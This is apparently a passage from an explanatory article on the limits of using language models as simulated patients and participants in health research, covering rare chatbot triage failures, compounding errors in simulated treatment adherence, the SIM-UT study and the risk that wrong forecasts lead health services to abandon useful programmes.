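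The models also assigned much less responsibility when the scenario explained that the patient could not have known about the health risk, while people's ratings barely changed. A simulated experiment on what patients knew would therefore have found a large effect that people do not show.

In the climate experiments, simulated people acted on their beliefs more readily than real people did. Here the models acted on their judgments less readily than people did, so researchers cannot correct the link between judgment and choice with one fixed adjustment. The human choices were also hypothetical and came mostly from educated people in Western countries. Hosseini and colleagues do not claim that the human answer is right, but a simulated participant has to reproduce it even if it is wrong.

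### What makes health behaviour harder to simulate

Serious outcomes are often rare. If 0.5% of patients need emergency care after a change of medicine, 1,000 records contain about five cases, too few to tell a true rate of 0.2% from one of 1%. Rare chatbot failures are as hard to find. In the study by Bean and colleagues, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. If a chatbot fails once in 100 conversations, a test of ten simulated conversations has about a 90% chance of missing the failure. A test of 300 has only a 5% chance of missing it, but only if simulated patients vary their wording as much as real people do.

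Treatments also last for months, and small errors build up when a model generates a series of decisions. Suppose 95% of an app's users continue from one week to the next, but the simulated rate is 98%. After 26 weeks, 26% of the real users remain, compared with 59% of the simulated ones, so a developer relying on the simulation might conclude that the app needs no reminders.

*SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated users to test chatbots that advise patients in Kenya, South Africa and India on how urgently they need care. The simulated users were based on real conversations, and local teams checked them. The paper notes that real users vary in language and literacy and have longer, more varied conversations, so developers still have to monitor the chatbots after launch. This method also has no conversations to draw on from people who never contact the service, and the people who are hardest to reach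 are often those a health service most needs to understand.

Medical records show what patients did but rarely why. A pharmacy record shows that a woman did not collect her blood pressure tablets, but she may have felt dizzy, run short of money or forgotten. Each reason calls for a different response, and a model that assumes the most plausible one may be wrong. A short question to the patient, like the morning report in Karine and Marlin's simulator, would reveal the reason.

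A wrong forecast can also do lasting harm if it leads a health service to drop something useful. In the Swedish vaccination trial, a health service that acted on a forecast of no effect would have abandoned a payment that worked. If a programme is wrongly forecast to work, the trial that follows will expose the mistake, but a programme wrongly forecast to fail usually never gets a trial. A health service that simulates 20 programmes and plans to test the best five could also test three chosen at random from the other 15. If one of those three works, some of the 12 untested programmes probably do too.
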